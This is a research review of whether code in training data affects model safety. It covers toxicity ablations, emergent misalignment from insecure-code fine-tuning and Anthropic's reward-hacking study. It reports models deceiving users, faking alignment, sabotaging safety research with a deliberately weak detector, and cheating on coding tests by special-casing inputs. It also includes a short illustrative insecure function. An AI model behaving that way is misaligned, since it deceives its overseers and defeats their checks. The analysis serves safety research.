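In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each to study the age, filtering and sources of training data. In one set of runs, they divided the Pile into nine domains and left out one at a time. The code domain, which also included mathematics, made up 19 percent of the data.

Each model then continued toxic prompts, non-toxic prompts, and prompts about gender, race or religion. An automatic classifier, the Perspective API, labelled continuations as toxic if they were profane, sexually explicit, insulting or threatening. Longpre and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to recognise hate speech and other offensive text. In the table, higher scores on the three types of prompt mean more toxic output, and the last two columns give average relative changes in percent.

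| Domain left out | Share of data | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Gender, race, religion | Toxic output overall | Recognising toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.9 | 45.4 | 4.6 | – | – |
| Code and mathematics | 19.1% | 87.6 | 46.5 | 4.7 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Books | 6.9% | 87.4 | 43.5 | 4.0 | −6.2 | −1.3 |
| OpenWeb (web pages) | 6.9% | 88.0 | 42.1 | 4.3 | −5.2 | −1.5 |
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 26.9% | 87.8 | 46.2 | 4.3 | −2.1 | −1.9 |
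| Wikipedia | 2.1% | 89.0 | 49.4 | 4.8 | +4.2 | −0.4 |
| Social | 1.2% | 85.4 | 47.2 | 4.7 | +0.4 | +0.1 |

Without code, toxic output became slightly less common after toxic prompts and slightly more common after the other two kinds of prompt. Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. Removing the social domain, barely 1 percent of the data, changed the first two scores more than removing code did. Even the result for books is uncertain, because about two-thirds of the overall drop comes from the prompts about gender, race and religion, where the score fell from 4.6 to 4.0 with margins of 0.7 and 0.8.

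Petty and colleagues object that the experiment did not control for the volume of data. The model without code had a corpus about a fifth smaller, so the effects of losing code and losing data could have cancelled out. A smaller corpus alone probably doesn't explain why leaving out books lowered toxic output, because leaving out legal documents, a slightly larger domain, raised it by 0.8 percent. The experiment covers only toxicity. The models had no later safety training, and nobody tested them for refusal, honesty or deception.

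### Psychology experiments on code models

*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 existing models on seven experiments that psychologists use on people. One measures risk-taking by having the model inflate an imaginary balloon to earn money, all of which it loses if the balloon pops. Others measure patience, exploration, and whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

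Coda-Forno and colleagues tested how code affects models' average performance and their "model-basedness", the tendency to plan using an understanding of how a situation works. To measure planning, they had the models choose a spaceship to planet X or planet Y in search of treasure. The ship reaches the chosen planet only 70 percent of the time, so a player might choose Y, land on X by accident and find treasure there. A player who repeats whatever was rewarded will then choose Y again, while one who plans will choose X, because that ship is more likely to return to the treasure.

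Larger models did better on both outcomes, but training on code had no substantial effect on either. This is weak evidence, because only three of the 35 models counted as code models, all of them versions of Code Llama. Coda-Forno and colleagues marked a model as "code" only if its developer had fine-tuned it on code. Their "no" group includes GPT-4 and text-davinci-002, although Fu and colleagues believed that OpenAI had made text-davinci-002 from a code model. The study therefore compares models that had a great deal of extra training on code with models that had often been trained on some code already.

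The experiments are also only loosely related to safety, since none of them gives a model the chance to harm or deceive anyone. But the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version took opposite approaches to risk on the balloon task, while scoring equally well. Training after pretraining can evidently reverse this kind of behaviour, so any effect of code on the base model might not last into the finished product.

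### Abuse, social judgement and capability

Removing code from the Pile hardly changed how much toxic output the models produced, even though it raised the proportion of everything else, including abusive prose, by almost a quarter. This counts against the argument that code makes models less toxic simply because it contains little abusive prose and so dilutes the abuse in the training data.

The kind of text that code replaces may matter more. If the differences in the table are real, replacing books with code would lower toxicity, and replacing Wikipedia with code would raise it. Longpre and colleagues found that toxic output increased when they filtered out low-quality web text, so developers can't assume that well-edited data makes a model less toxic.

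*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) controls for data volume, which the Pile experiment did not. BabyLMs are small models trained on a corpus closer in size to the amount of language a child encounters. In this corpus, 3.39 percent of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing them significantly reduced the models' bias and slightly lowered performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences lowered performance just as much but reduced bias less. The toxic and hateful text therefore contributed to the bias beyond its effect on data volume, and replacing it with code would probably help, though this result gives no reason to think code would help more than any other harmless text.

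The mixture experiments offer little support for the argument that code weakens social judgement by displacing writing about people. In Fan and colleagues' models, scores on social situations tended to rise with the share of code, though not significantly. In Petty and colleagues' models, scores on indirect replies stayed close to chance whatever the mixture.

The Pile experiment gives the argument some indirect support. Recognising hate speech takes a kind of social judgement, and models became slightly worse at it when pretrained without books or web pages, but not when pretrained without code. A developer who replaced those sources with code might get a model that produces less abuse but is also worse at detecting it. Longpre and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they filtered toxic documents out of web text. Understanding people is also different from treating them well, since a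 good grasp of social situations could help a model comfort someone or manipulate them.

Another worry is that code makes models more capable and therefore able to do more harm. For example, a model must be able to write working programs to write working malware. The gain in capability is well supported for programming. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, including standalone programs raised the one-billion-parameter model's HumanEval score from 2.4 to 24.4 percent. The five-billion-parameter model's score on a test covering several programming languages rose from 9.1 to 28.8 percent.

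However, none of these experiments tested a harmful task, such as breaking into a computer, and the models were far too weak to be dangerous programmers. For capabilities beyond programming, the evidence is as mixed as it is for reasoning in general, and CogBench found no sign that code models plan better. Greater ability leads to harm only if the model is willing to misuse it or someone can make it do so. The capability argument is a good reason to carefully test models trained on more code, but it gives no reason to expect them to be more willing to cause harm.

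### Pretraining documents that do change behaviour

Other experiments show that pretraining data can affect alignment. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. More synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while more documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45 to 9 percent. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

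In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) changed the data more broadly. They used a safety classifier to filter 600 billion tokens and generated another 100 billion by rewriting harmful web text in a safer context. They also turned harmful prompts into examples of refusal and tagged unsafe passages so that the model could avoid producing similar text. The success rate of attempts to get harmful output fell from 38.8 to 8.4 percent. Because this drop reflects several changes, it doesn't show how much the filtering contributed.

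Neither result implies that the share of code affects safety behaviour. Tice and colleagues' documents describe the same behaviour that the tests measure, and Maini and colleagues' data include direct examples of refusal. A function that sorts a list contains nothing comparable, though comments, documentation and discussion threads may. The experiments do show that pretraining data can have a detectable effect on safety and that this effect can survive later training, so a study of code would be worth running.

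A study of how the share of code affects safety behaviour would have to keep the amount of text about AI constant. Otherwise, under a fixed training budget, raising the share of code from zero to half would halve that text, which could itself change alignment. Alternatively, researchers could add code without removing any text and compare the results with language-only controls. They would need to train each mixture with several random seeds, give every model the same later training, and test safety before and after that later training.

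Experiments should also control for capability, because a model that can't follow instructions will fail to carry out a harmful request and may look safe for that reason. Each harmful request should therefore be paired with a harmless one of similar difficulty. The requests should come in both prose and code, because safety training given in prose may carry over imperfectly to requests written as code, as *Probing AI Safety with Source Code* (Narayan, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) argues.

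Researchers could start without pretraining new models, by testing Magnusson and colleagues' existing models with and without code for toxicity. The largest of these are not much smaller than the models Longpre and colleagues tested for toxicity. Tests of refusal or deception would probably need larger models. A new study should also record how much of its code is insecure, because fine-tuning on insecure code can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model's harmful behaviour extends well beyond programming.

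## Insecure code and misbehaviour outside programming

Unlike the mixture experiments, fine-tuning experiments have tested whether code that is bad in a particular way can make a model deceptive or malicious. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code. The model then sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or argued that AI should enslave humans when asked about subjects unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment, and the term now also covers cases caused by other kinds of bad examples. *Nature* published a later version of the study in 2026.

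### The same programs, with and without a good reason

The training set contained 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply that had a security flaw, as Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) explain in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study that repeated the experiment. The users did not ask for the flaws, and the replies did not mention them. An invented reply to a request for a function that saves an uploaded file might be:

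```
def save_upload(path, data):
    with open(path, "wb") as f:
        f.write(data)
    os.chmod(path, 0o777)
```

The function does its job, but the last line lets anyone with an account on the computer change the file or run it.

To test for effects outside programming, Betley and colleagues asked the model free-form questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what it would do as ruler of the world. Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. In the usual version of this test, an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, a threshold that excludes gibberish. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) uses this version.

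On eight such questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time. But Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues picked those eight after seeing that they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 percent, which is a fairer estimate of how often the model misbehaved.

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on two control datasets, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe in *Conditional misalignment*:

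| Dataset | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Broad misalignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary code | Insecure code, without warning | Yes |
| Secure | Ordinary code | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Insecure code, for a legitimate purpose such as a class | The same insecure code | No |

The secure dataset shows that fine-tuning on code does not have this effect by itself. The educational dataset contains the same flawed programs as the insecure one, but the model trained on it did not become misaligned, so the flaws alone are not enough to cause misalignment. The two datasets differ in what the replies imply about the assistant. An assistant that gives the function above to an unsuspecting user is either careless or malicious, while one that gives a vulnerable program to a teacher who asked for it is helping. Betley and colleagues suggested that the educational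 data is harmless because one can explain the assistant's replies without assuming bad intentions.

Training on other kinds of bad examples produces the same effect without any code, which supports this reading. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write wrong advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,000 examples, one set per subject. Every set caused more broad misalignment than insecure code did. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how they generated the advice and partly to the grading, because a model trained on code often answers in code, which does not count as misaligned.

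The coding format itself may also weaken the effect. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as Python functions that return the advice, and rewrote insecure programs as conversations in which the assistant recommends the same flawed code. With the same content, the coding format produced less misalignment than the advice format in every model and dataset they tested, by 52.5 percent on average.

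The intent explanation is incomplete, though. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the educational dataset and found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. When they added classroom wording like that in the training requests to the same questions, 7.1 percent of answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording, so the wording alone did not cause the misalignment. An innocent reason for the insecure code evidently stopped the bad behaviour from spreading to ordinary conversation, but GPT-4.1 still associated that behaviour with requests that sounded like the training data. For GPT-4o, the rate with classroom wording was only 0.3 percent.

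### How reliable the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest test so far, with GPT-4o and 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model once on secure code and once on insecure code, and measured emergent misalignment as the difference between the two. This removes whatever damage any fine-tuning would do. These are the results for GPT-4o, in percent, with higher scores being better:

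| Test | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 51.4 | 50.0 | 26.9 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods) | 75.5 | 83.0 | 63.5 |
| Schreiber and Goldstein's own alignment test | 91.8 | 90.4 | 77.0 |
| Machiavelli (ethical conduct in text games) | 84.6 | 80.8 | 66.9 |
| StrongREJECT (refusing harmful requests) | 99.0 | 99.0 | 98.1 |

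The two fine-tuned versions differ most on deception, by 23.1 points. This fits the intent explanation, because providing flawed code without disclosing the flaws is a form of deception. Refusals hardly changed, so the model had not simply lost its safety training. It still refused harmful requests but gave harmful answers to innocent ones. On TruthfulQA, part of the 19.5-point gap comes from the secure version, which scored 7.5 points higher than the original model.

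The open models were far less consistent. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned in both runs, which used different random seeds. Three others did so in one run, and the rest in neither. This count depends heavily on the significance threshold. In their weaker runs, Llama-3.1-70B got worse by 0.99 points on a ten-point scale, which just missed significance (p = 0.051), while Qwen3-235B got worse by 1.02 points, which was significant.

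Insecure code tended to affect larger models more, with a correlation of 0.67 between model size and the strength of the effect. That figure comes from 13 models and depends on the few above 200 billion parameters. It also uses an outside estimate for the size of GPT-4o, which OpenAI has not published. With bad medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models tested became misaligned and the correlation with size rose to 0.90.

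The other proposed predictor is how well aligned a model was initially. Schreiber and Goldstein found that better-aligned models lost more alignment when fine-tuned on insecure code (r = −0.60). But in an appendix they report that initial alignment does not predict the difference between the versions fine-tuned on insecure and secure code (r = −0.15). Well-aligned models may have more alignment to lose from any fine-tuning, in which case initial alignment is of little use for predicting emergent misalignment in particular.

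Li and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with a threshold near 200 billion parameters. They fine-tuned four models of 27 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code, and the models' answers to 2,000 prompts from real chatbot users averaged 27.7 on a 100-point scale of evilness. The two studies measured different things, which may explain much of the conflict. Schreiber and Goldstein had models complete neutral sentences about topics such as betrayal and power, then subtracted the score of the version trained on secure code. Li and colleagues scored the answers directly. Some of their users probably wanted programming help, and an insecure program could get a high score even if the model was not more broadly misaligned.

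### Remedies that may only hide the problem

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each open model during fine-tuning and looked for the latest copy that was not significantly more misaligned than its secure counterpart. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, that copy had already learned at least 90 percent of the task. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, it was saved at step 8 of 40.

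Stopping training early therefore looks like a way to prevent misalignment with little loss of task performance, although a difference that is not yet statistically significant may still be real. For GPT-4o, whose intermediate versions OpenAI does not release to customers, cutting the learning rate to 3 percent of the default removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 percent of the task performance. For models trained on reckless medical advice, early stopping could not prevent misalignment without losing more than a tenth of the task performance, probably because such advice is so close to what the alignment test measures.

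In another simple remedy, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on about 200 benign examples, which fully suppressed the misalignment on their test. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that such remedies remove the problem. They tested models with the standard questions, then repeated the questions with a coding prompt that told the model to fill in a template and put its answer in a Python string.

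The models trained on a single dataset of insecure code and benign conversations would have seemed safe to a developer who used only the standard questions, but they often gave misaligned answers under the coding prompt. Even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. Under the coding prompt, the rate was 25.0 percent, and it was still 22.3 percent when insecure code made up only 20 percent of the data. The corresponding rates for GPT-4.1 were 43.3 and 31.2 percent.

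The same pattern is much weaker when the benign data comes afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Misalignment fell almost to zero on the standard questions and was 0.41 percent under the coding prompt. They describe the second rate as ten times higher, but with eight questions, 100 answers to each and three models, the difference is between about one misaligned answer and about ten out of 2,400. The original GPT-4o gave none, so some misalignment probably survived, but the benign training removed nearly all of it.

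Schreiber and Goldstein's early stopping has not gone through the same test, but they did try adversarial prompts, and the results differed between models. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 resisted these prompts about as well as the version trained on secure code, while the early-stopped Qwen3-235B did about as badly as the fully trained insecure version. Stopping early had apparently hidden the misalignment in Qwen3-235B without preventing it.

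### Villains from the web, or distance from the training data?

Why should bad programs lead to bad medical advice? Wang and colleagues' answer is that the model has learned from its pretraining data to imitate many kinds of character, some of them malicious, and that fine-tuning on harmful replies strengthens one of the malicious ones. They looked for this inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into a large number of features, each of which ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept:

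1. They trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's activity while it read part of its own pretraining data.
2. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning on bad examples, and kept the 1,000 out of 2.1 million that had grown most.
3. They added each of these features to the activity of the original GPT-4o to see whether it caused misalignment. They also subtracted features from the misaligned models to see whether their behaviour improved.

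Ten features stood out. Wang and colleagues could use the strongest, which they call the "toxic persona", to make the original model misaligned and to suppress misalignment in the fine-tuned ones. It was active in all the misaligned models they examined. More direct evidence came from a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini without safety training. After reinforcement learning that rewarded insecure code, it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was playing a "bad boy" character.

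Vetter and colleagues investigated which pretraining documents such characters might come from. They looked for similar features in four open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned on harmful medical, legal and security advice. Adding a single feature to Gemma 3 produced misaligned answers 62 percent of the time, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning. They then ran the models over a million web pages and ranked the pages by how strongly they activated each feature. The top pages were largely about villains, domination and manipulation, and many came from blogs or from fan sites about fictional characters. Some features responded to sarcasm and mockery on any subject.

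This suggests that models learn malicious characters from stories and opinion pieces, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from code. The search covered only Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, and not source files from code repositories. Common Crawl was also a substitute for the models' real pretraining data, which is not public. Finally, a page that activates a feature is not necessarily one the model learned the feature from.

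Vetter and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the pages they had found. This human-written text made the models incoherent but rarely misaligned, even when it was reformatted as answers to questions. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new question-and-answer pairs based on the same pages, up to 10.4 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.0 percent for pairs based on random pages under the same settings. Harmful subject matter therefore contributed to the effect, but only when it was written as an assistant's reply or in a language model's wording. The experiment does not separate these two factors.

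Li and colleagues argue that the model generalises from its training examples to similar prompts, rather than adopting an evil persona. To test this, they ran the training prompts through each model before fine-tuning and averaged its internal activity to find a central point. They then measured how far each new prompt lay from that point. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the centre drew more evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. The true relationship is probably weaker, because they averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer of each model that gave the best result.

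Their account fits the conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found, because a coding prompt makes any question more like the insecure-code data. It explains less about the effects of small changes in wording. Adding a random word fragment to the end of a question could considerably change how evil the answers were, and distance did not predict these changes.

The case against personas is less convincing. Li and colleagues argue that if fine-tuning produced an evil persona, the model should behave like one instructed to be evil. On average, distance and evilness were uncorrelated in instructed models (−0.08) but strongly correlated in models fine-tuned on insecure code (−0.75). However, the correlation for instructed models varied widely. The two correlations were almost the same for Olmo (−0.66 and −0.65) and had opposite signs for Gemma.

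Olmo models trained on different data provide stronger evidence against a single shared persona. The internal change that accompanies misalignment after training on bad medical advice was almost unrelated to the change after training on insecure code. Removing the medical-advice change from the medically trained model cut its misalignment from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, while removing the insecure-code change raised it to 15.3 percent. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that one feature was involved in misalignment across all their datasets in GPT-4o. Both accounts may be partly right. Pretraining could supply several malicious characters, and a prompt's similarity to the fine-tuning data could determine when one appears.

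Another way to connect the programs to the harmful answers is to compare their gradients, as influence functions do. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, did this in two models that were already misaligned. They scored each of the 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure programs by how closely its gradient matched those of the model's own harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. A random insecure program scored higher than a random secure one 86.5 percent of the time in a version of Mistral and 60.4 percent of the time in a version of Qwen-Coder, compared with 50 percent by chance. For these models, learning to write insecure code was somewhat similar to learning to give harmful answers, but the results don't show whether this was true before the fine-tuning that made them misaligned.

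### Do models with more code react differently?

A model that has seen a lot of code might be less affected by fine-tuning on insecure programs, because it has learned that flaws are common and mostly accidental. But it might also be more affected, because it is better at recognising a flaw that no honest programmer would leave in. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a general model and its coding version on the same insecure programs and comparing how often each misbehaves.

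Suitable pairs of models exist, such as Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Li and colleagues used both, but they compared prompts within each model and did not compare the two models' overall misalignment. Betley and colleagues' misaligned Qwen-Coder shows that extra training on code does not make a model immune to misalignment. The difference between Qwen-Coder and Mistral in the gradient study does not establish that coding models connect insecure programs less closely with harmful behaviour, because the two models come from different developers and differ in much besides code.

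Whether a code-heavy pretraining mixture changes a model's susceptibility to misbehaviour outside programming is still an open question, and even comparing a well-matched pair of coding and general-purpose models would not fully settle it. Coding versions have usually had more training in total, as with Code Llama, and often different instruction tuning. A coding model may also answer more questions with code. Dubiński and colleagues exclude such answers in some of their tests, and Wang and colleagues' grader does not treat them as misaligned, so a coding model could look safer than it is.

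### Cheating on coding tasks

Few developers would deliberately fine-tune a model on insecure code, but reinforcement learning on programming tasks is routine and can reward similar behaviour. If the reward depends on passing tests, a model may learn to pass them without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. It might write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs, or one that exits before the tests run.

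*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues), published by Anthropic in November 2025, examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments used in the development of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, misalignment rose sharply on all their tests when the model learned to cheat.

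The misbehaviour went well beyond programming. CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad* lists sabotage of safety research, cooperation with hackers, framing colleagues and pretending to be aligned. In one test, the model worked as a customer service agent and received a customer request containing a hidden offer from a hacking group. The group promised to free the model from its restrictions if it planted a back door for them. The model declined, but its reasoning focused on the risk of getting caught. In another test, described in The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers asked for help with code for the safety study itself, and the model wrote a deliberately weak tool for detecting misalignment.

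The model was told about the cheats through hints in the prompt or synthetic documents added to the training data. This was meant to ensure that it would find them, so the experiment does not show how often a model would discover them unaided. The documents could also have caused misalignment by themselves. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), Anthropic's researchers found that documents about reward hacking had no effect on misalignment before reinforcement learning only when they made up 1 percent of the data. At that level, the later misbehaviour must have come from learning to cheat, either alone or in combination with the documents.

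Ordinary safety training, which rewards the responses people prefer, only partly fixed the misalignment. The model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned in programming contexts, much as Dubiński and colleagues later saw with insecure code. An inoculation prompt, a line in the training instructions describing cheating as acceptable, worked better. It cut misalignment by roughly 75 to 90 percent even though the model still cheated more than 99 percent of the time, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Study Ties 'Reward Hacking' to Broad Misalignment*. Instructions that strictly forbade cheating made misalignment worse. Anthropic already uses inoculation prompts when training Claude, according to The Decoder.

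As with the educational dataset, the model produces the same bad code, but a legitimate reason for producing it prevents most of the wider harm. Inoculation prompting may also have the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an inoculation prompt and found that other system prompts, even harmless ones such as an instruction to be truthful, could bring misalignment back. The effect was smaller but still present when the model trained on its own outputs, as in reinforcement learning.

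Attempts to reproduce Anthropic's experiment have had mixed results:

- Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that only cheating could pass them. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, and an inoculation prompt prevented it.
- Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, ran a similar experiment at the UK AI Security Institute. They also saw some misalignment, but Jose and Stastny note that they found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts.
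- Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment in a model that cheated on real coding tasks, though it was more likely to deceive and to sabotage oversight.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, a follow-up from Anthropic, Qi, Wright and colleagues report that the model they trained into Hacker-Opus never carried out unauthorised cyberattacks before it learned to cheat. They consider this cheating, known as reward hacking, a plausible cause of the attacks that followed.

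Jose and Stastny mainly tested whether documents could replace an inoculation prompt. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents (about 200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses in software, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. The model then described reward hacking favourably and defended it in debate. But once it had learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs for models that had only received hints in the prompt.

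Of these experiments, this one is closest to pretraining because it used plain next-token prediction on documents. It shows that text about programming can change how a model generalises from later training, in the opposite direction to what the developers intended. However, the documents were prose about cheating, which is very different from nearly all of the code in a normal corpus.

### From ordinary text to insecure code

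Fine-tuning on prose can also make a model's code less secure. In *SoK*, a review of security in AI coding tools, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on toxic or benign online comments. They then had the models solve the HumanEval programming problems and used two automatic checkers to look for vulnerabilities in the code. In relative terms, the vulnerability rate rose by 16 percent after training on benign comments and by 34 percent after training on toxic ones. The programs worked at least as well as before.

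The comparison between toxic and benign comments is more reliable, because the two sets were the same size and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.004). It suggests that a hostile tone carries over into careless or harmful code, which would be emergent misalignment in reverse. The 16 percent rise after benign comments could have a more ordinary cause, since training on any material far from code may make a model write more careless code. HumanEval is also poorly suited to testing for security holes, because its short problems seldom involve passwords, files or networks. Pylint, one of the two checkers, mostly reports general faults in code.

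Qwen2.5-Coder deteriorated less than Llama, with an average rise of 9.5 percent compared with 27.3 percent. Wu and colleagues think its extra training on code made it more robust, but it also has four times as many parameters and comes from a different model family, which could also explain the difference. In the longest training runs, the rises were closer, at 24.2 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder and 30.9 percent for Llama, so any protection was limited.

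### What this implies for code in the pretraining mixture

The harm in these experiments came from training on examples in which an assistant cheated or gave users bad code they had not asked for. Ordinary code had no comparable effect. After fine-tuning on 5,400 examples of secure code, GPT-4o's scores for deception and refusal barely changed, and its score for truthfulness rose. This evidence comes from fine-tuning, but it does not support the idea that training on competent code makes a model malicious.

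Insecure code is common in public repositories, so pretraining data certainly contains some. The experiments do not show that it causes misalignment when used in pretraining. Unlike the experiments' training examples, files on GitHub are not replies to trusting users, and most of their flaws are mistakes. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written pages about villains and domination, which were not replies either, and found that this did not cause misalignment. They did not test human-written code or pretraining, so their result is only indirect evidence that insecure code in pretraining data is harmless.

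Flawed programs also make up a small part of a pretraining corpus, whereas they were all or much of the data in most of these experiments. Their smaller share does not rule out a similar effect, because models trained on a mixture with one-fifth insecure code still misbehaved under a coding prompt. If insecure code in pretraining has such an effect, it would most likely appear when the model is programming, so tests that use only ordinary conversation could miss it. The fine-tuning results also suggest that later training on good examples would remove most of the effect.

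None of the experiments varied the amount of ordinary code in pretraining, so they cannot show whether a model trained on 40 percent code would be safer or more dangerous than one trained on 10 percent. They give developers no reason to leave out competent code, but they are a reason to test a finished model's honesty and safety while it is writing programs as well as in conversation, and to make sure it cannot earn rewards by cheating on coding tasks.

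## What developers disclose about code in frontier models

The companies behind the strongest commercial models seldom report how much of their training data is code, so outsiders cannot tell which experimental mixtures those models resemble. The clearest figures come from developers who let anyone download their models and describe the training data in a technical report.

### Shares in open models

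The usual example of a rising share is Meta's Llama series, with 4.5 percent code in Llama 2 (2023) and 17 percent in Llama 3 (2024). The 17 percent comes from Meta's report on Llama 3, but the 4.5 percent is less certain. Meta's paper on the original LLaMA lists 4.5 percent as the share of GitHub files in that model's data, while the Llama 2 paper doesn't break its data down by source. The figure is still a reasonable estimate for Llama 2, because Meta announced that the Llama 3 data contained four times more code than the Llama 2 data, and a quarter of 17 percent is 4.25 percent.

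This reading assumes that Meta meant four times the share, rather than four times the number of tokens. Llama 3 trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so 17 percent is about 2.7 trillion tokens of code. A quarter of that would be a third of Llama 2's 2 trillion tokens. This is hard to reconcile with the Llama 2 paper's table of languages, which puts only about 8 percent of the data under "unknown", a category that, according to the paper, includes some of the code. If the share was 4.5 percent, Llama 2 trained on 90 billion tokens of code, and the amount grew almost thirtyfold in one generation.

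Technical reports from the Allen Institute, Nvidia, DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen) and Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) vary in how much they disclose. The figures below cover pretraining and exclude any separate later phase such as cooldown, except that Qwen3's total covers all its pretraining stages and Nemotron's includes a final trillion tokens of continued training.

| Model | Tokens (trillions) | Code share | What counts as code |
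|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (2023) | 1.4 | 4.5% | GitHub files, with StackExchange listed separately at 2% |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 15.6 | 17% | No exact definition |
| Nemotron-4 340B (2024) | 9 | 15% | Source code in 43 programming languages |
| OLMo 2 (2024) | 3.9 | 2.1% | Source files |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 14.8 | Not disclosed | No exact definition |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 5.9 | 6.9% | Source files and Markdown, selected for educational value |
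| Kimi K2 (2025) | 15.5 | Not disclosed | One of four domains, beside web text, mathematics and knowledge |
| Qwen3 (2025) | 36 | Not disclosed | Includes synthetic code |

The Olmo percentages are calculated from the code token counts in the two reports, 83 billion for OLMo 2 and 409 billion for Olmo 3. The models in the table all date from 2025 or earlier, and practice may have changed since. Every share in the table is below the 25 percent that worked best in Cohere's small models, but the definitions of code differ too much for a strict comparison. By Cohere's broader definition, which includes StackExchange, the original LLaMA's training data was at least 6.5 percent code.

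A small share of code can still be a large amount. Code is 6.9 percent of Olmo 3's data, which amounts to slightly more than the 400 billion tokens of text and code combined that each of Cohere's main recipes used. If models benefit mainly from seeing a minimum amount of code rather than a minimum proportion, nearly all the models in the table passed any threshold that the small experiments could have detected.

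Meta and the Allen Institute both used small models to help choose their mixtures. Meta trained several on different mixtures, used the results to predict how a large model would perform with each mixture, and then tested the best candidate at a larger size. The Allen Institute trained many very small models and fitted a formula that relates the mixture to the prediction error. Both procedures choose the shares of all sources together, so the share of code depends on how useful the other sources were as well as how useful code was. Both also rely on small models to rank mixtures correctly, and Magnusson and colleagues found that small models do so about 80 percent of the time.

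Alibaba gave a more direct reason for the share of code in Qwen2.5-Coder, a 2024 programming model made by continued pretraining. Its researchers compared mixtures with 100, 85 and 70 percent code, filling the rest with text and mathematics, and found that 70 percent worked best overall, even though the model was meant for programming.

DeepSeek and Alibaba report increases in code data for their general models without saying how large the increases were. DeepSeek reports that it raised the proportion of mathematics and programming data between its second and third generations. Alibaba's Qwen3 had a second pretraining stage of about 5 trillion tokens, with a higher proportion of science, coding and reasoning material than the first. A single figure for code's share of the whole run would hide that change, and Cohere's results suggest that it matters when in training code is used.

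### System cards

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish a system card or model card with each major model. These documents deal mostly with safety tests and safeguards and describe the training data only briefly.

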